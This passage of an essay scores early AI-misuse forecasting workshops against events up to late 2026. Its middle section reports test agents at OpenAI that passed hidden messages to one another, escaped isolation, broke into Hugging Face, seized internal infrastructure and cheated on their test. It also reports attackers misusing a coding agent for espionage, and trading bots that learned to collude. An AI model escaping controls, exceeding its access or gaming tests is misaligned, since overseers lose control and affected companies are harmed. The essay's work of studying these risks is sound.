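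Organisers could prevent much of this by stating in each scenario what would count as it coming true. For the voice-cloning scenario, the criterion might read: "By the end of 2030, a bank or its regulator confirms that criminals used a cloned voice to steal at least £1 million." Someone who took no part in the workshop could then score the scenarios.

### Scenarios that still have time to happen

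The reported horizon for the Arizona scenarios runs from 2022 to 2042, and about a quarter of it has passed. The London horizon runs to 2034, and a little over half of it has passed. An event counts as a miss only if it hasn't happened by the end of the horizon, although its absence before then is some evidence against the scenario.

Suppose an expert in 2019 gave a scenario a 60% chance of happening by 2034, spread evenly over the 15 years. Half the period then passes without the event. Half of the 60% is still to come, and the 40% chance that it never happens is unchanged, so the expert's new estimate should be:

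0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) ≈ 43%

That is lower than 60%, but a long way from zero.

Scoring a list before its forecast period ends can also make it look more accurate than it is. A scenario can come true early, but it usually can't be judged wrong until the period ends. If ten of a list's 20 scenarios will happen, at an even rate over 15 years, then halfway through five have happened and none has definitely failed. Every scenario settled by then has come true, even though half the list will turn out to be wrong.

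### The record up to November 2026

| Scenario | Did it occur? | In time? | By the described path? | At the described scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that passes for a person's own writing (Arizona) | Largely | Yes, well before 2030 | The contributors gave little detail | Not the extreme version, in which online communication becomes unusable |
| Fraud with fake audio or video (all three lists) | Yes | Yes | Yes, though well-known cases hit companies | London set no scale |
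| Autonomous cyber agents (Arizona) | Yes | Yes, before 2032 | Partly | Much smaller |
| A system exceeding limits on its resources or access (Arizona) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Smaller, but it reached another company |
| AI-driven market manipulation (Arizona and London) | Unsettled | Still open | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons (Oxford and London) | Unsettled | Open to 2034 for London | Unsettled | Unsettled |

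The first four scenarios pass the loosest test, but none clearly passes all four tests. Some differ from what happened, and others are too vague to check.

### Synthetic text and impersonation

Arizona's contributors expected convincing imitations of a friend's emails by 2030. Software can now write text that people mistake for a human's. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI system at once, then decide which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges judged it to be the human 73% of the time.

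A 2024 experiment supports the London delegates' decision to put tailored phishing in their top group, at least on whether it would work. In the experiment, by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, 54% clicked a link in personalised emails that AI had researched and written by itself. The click rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for generic ones. Criminals don't need emails that people couldn't tell from their friends' real ones. Imitating a friend that well is harder than passing for a person, because it takes knowledge of the friend's habits and shared history.

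Fraud with cloned voices came within about a month of the London workshop. In March 2019, the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to criminals because he thought he was speaking to his boss at the German parent company. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, said the criminals had used software to imitate the boss's voice. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fakes.

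The London workshop ranked impersonation as its top crime, so this is probably the best prediction on any of the lists. The delegates were less accurate about the victims. They rated the crime high on all four measures but lowest on profit, partly because they expected impersonators to get money more easily from individuals than from institutions. Criminals do use cloned voices on families, but the energy firm and Arup were both institutions, and a single fraud can take far more from a company than most families own.

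### Autonomous cyberattacks

In 2017, contributors to the Arizona workshop expected autonomous cyber agents in less than 15 years. A year later, Brundage and colleagues reported that they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they cited a survey at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected one within 12 months. Nobody can score that forecast properly because, as Brundage and colleagues noted, the traces of an attack may not show whether AI, simple automation or a person carried it out.

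The evidence is clearer when attackers use a company's own AI service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a first-hand account of suspicious activity the company noticed on its coding tool in September 2025. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the tool into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

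People still chose the targets, and the AI made mistakes, inventing some login details and presenting public information as secret. The word "autonomous" therefore overstates the AI's independence, although a human team would have needed far longer to do the same work.

The path also differed from the Arizona scenario in a way that made the attack easier to stop. The contributors had imagined purpose-built military software, hidden inside an isolated network and perhaps too expensive to remove. The real attackers depended on accounts with an American company, which banned them as it found them over about ten days. Account bans don't work on AI models that attackers run themselves. According to Kumari, the system Google found in 2026 also used models that its operator could run locally.

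Other cases followed in the autumn of 2026. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the first five attacks using AI agents that Switzerland has confirmed. Four succeeded, including two on critical infrastructure. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI warning that criminals had used one freely available AI tool since at least August against organisations in finance, government and other sectors. The FBI said the tool let people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once. This resembles another part of the Arizona entry, in which small criminal groups obtain methods that once required elite hackers.

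Anthropic and Google each described their case as a first, 12 months apart. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic meant a large attack without *substantial* human involvement and Google meant one without any human involvement at the stages it observed. The date of "the first autonomous cyberattack" therefore depends on the scorer's definition. The choice of definition doesn't change the result here, because both dates are well before 2032, but it would matter for a scenario with an earlier deadline.

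The Arizona contributors strongly emphasized stealth, and so far they seem to have been wrong. Otto reports that the tools Google studied give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. But investigators are most likely to find noisy attacks, so the known cases would look like this even if some quieter agents were also at work.

### Agents that got past their limits

In the Arizona workshop's task scheduler scenario, the worry was that a system might get around the limits on its resources. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

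According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. Without being told to, they found ways to leave one another messages, got online, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained a limited amount of private data and later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

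Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Many agents had already got the answer by cheating, but believed the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

Like the scheduler, OpenAI's agents had a narrow target, pursued it with more access than the engineers intended, and caused trouble without malice. They also overloaded and knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services on 4 July, much as the scheduler crowds out other work. But the scheduler gains its extra machines when an engineer changes a setting, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through security controls. The incident also ended differently, without anyone having to drive to a remote data centre to switch off the servers. OpenAI's staff noticed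 unusual activity on 19 July and began shutting the tests down.

Companies have reasons to present such events favourably, so outside investigators are important. Two people from METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. The agents worked out a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

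The investigators confirmed the central point, that the agents had coordinated the attack. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agents had begun leaving messages in May and gained control of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The public has mainly OpenAI's account of what happened before and after the dates investigated.

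The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Arizona's contributors therefore deserve credit for the general idea, especially since some of their contemporaries would have thought it far-fetched.

The 20-page programme also has one line that seems to describe the agents' message board. It suggests that malicious software would be harder to stop if each copy could try new attacks and pass the results to the other copies. But the line appears under the topic of democracy and information, and a reader in 2017 would have had no reason to single it out. If scorers can search a whole document after the event, they will nearly always find something that fits.

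### Markets and driverless vehicles

People were using computers to manipulate markets before any of these lists were written, so an event would count as a success for the Arizona or London list only if there were evidence of what AI added.

In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and American share prices dipped by a fraction of a percent for a few minutes. Many people thought AI had produced the picture. In 2013, hackers had briefly wiped about $136 billion off share values without AI, by taking over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posting a false report of explosions at the White House. The 2023 episode is the kind of event the scenario describes, but it had a smaller effect than the 2013 hoax, and nobody has shown that its author was trying to move the market.

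Trading software could also cause harm that is hard to see from outside. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found in simulations that trading programs can learn to collude without communicating. In a real market, this collusion might look like ordinary trading, so the absence of a scandal is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened than it would be for a crime with an obvious victim.

Vehicle attacks are much easier to notice. On 1 January 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. The attack doesn't count towards the driverless-vehicle scenario because a person was driving, though the harm was similar. Criminals may not bother with driverless cars because taking one over means defeating its safety systems, while hiring a truck takes no technical skill. The London delegates recognised this obstacle but still rated driverless attacks as highly achievable.

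It is too early to call that rating wrong. Fully driverless cars were not on general sale or in wide commercial use in 2019, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Attackers will probably have far more opportunities in the second half of the London period than in the first, so the calculation above, which assumes an even spread, would make this scenario look less likely than it is.

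### Harms that the lists missed or ranked low

A harm missing from a list counts as a miss only if the workshop's rules would have allowed it on the list. Two kinds of harm have become prominent since the workshops, and the lists treated them differently.

| List | Harm from companion chatbots | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Within the rules, but not among the scenarios | No specific scenario, though one entry mentions blackmail and ruined reputations |
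| Oxford | Outside the rules when nobody intends harm | Within the rules, but not among the examples in the scenarios chapter |
| London | Largely outside the rules, which covered crime | No category of its own; blackmail and stalking are the nearest |

*Companion chatbots* are programs that people talk to as friends, partners or confidants. In 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company that runs such chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In 2025, parents in California sued OpenAI after the death of their 16-year-old son. Both families alleged that a chatbot had contributed to the death. A lawsuit doesn't prove that, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. But many users are vulnerable. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit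 signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

Brundage and colleagues mentioned chatbots that win people's trust through long conversations, but only as a tool for criminals. Unintended harm was outside their scope, so omitting it was not a mistake. The Arizona workshop could have included such harm, because the technology appeared possible, the harm fell within the time limit, and the reported rules set no minimum severity. Its medical adviser scenario came closest. The contributors worried about people relying on systems that know them better than they know themselves, but they were thinking about control over society rather than harm to one lonely teenager.

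The shortlist missed this, but somebody may have submitted a scenario about chatbots that the organisers left out. The idea was already available. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

The lists failed more clearly on sexual deepfakes. The word "deepfake" comes from an internet user who posted fake pornographic videos of celebrities in late 2017, after the Arizona and Oxford workshops but more than a year before the London one. In 2019, the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, and 96% of them were pornography made without the consent of the people shown. All three workshops discussed fake video, but their examples were mostly about politicians, fraud and war.

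The scoring at the London workshop may explain part of this, because the delegates gave less weight to crimes, such as stalking, that affect one person at a time. That reasoning is flawed because such crimes can still have an enormous number of victims. Each sexual deepfake hurts a particular person, but the same software can produce millions of them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026.

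The 2026 Delphi panel may be repeating the mistake with chatbots by ranking overreliance so low for severity, though this will be easier to judge once its five-year period ends.

### How much three lists can prove

Because of the overlaps between the Arizona, Oxford and London workshops, their shared success with impersonation is closer to one success than to three.

The lists should also be compared with a simple baseline. In 2017, anyone could have written a list by assuming that criminals would soon use AI for whatever they already did. That list would have included phishing, fraud by impersonation, hacking, blackmail and market manipulation, which cover most of the workshops' successes. It would also have included sexual deepfakes, because people had been making fake nude photographs for decades. It would not have included agents that break into another company to pass a test. On this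 evidence, the workshops added most on accidents and less on crime.

The London workshop's ranking is harder to test than its list, because a fair test must include the crimes at the bottom. Forgery of art and music came last, partly because the delegates doubted it would work. By 2023, someone had made thousands of dollars by selling fans AI-generated songs as leaked recordings by the singer Frank Ocean. The delegates had underestimated the technology, but they were probably right that the harm would be small. Judging the whole ranking would require estimating the total harm from every crime on it, which is difficult because victims of blackmail and stalking often don't report these crimes.

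Researchers outside AI have checked early lists more systematically. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. A panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications to be correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. In *Ten Years On*, William Sutherland and colleagues (2019) reviewed all 15 issues from an early conservation horizon scan. Some, such as microplastics, had become major concerns, and others had not.

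Both reviews covered every item, including the forgotten ones, so readers can see how often the forecasters were wrong. That rate is not a good guide to AI scenarios, because Kahn and Wiener listed what they thought likely, whereas a worst-case workshop deliberately asks for outcomes that may never happen. If every scenario on a workshop's list came true, the organisers would probably have been too cautious about what they included.
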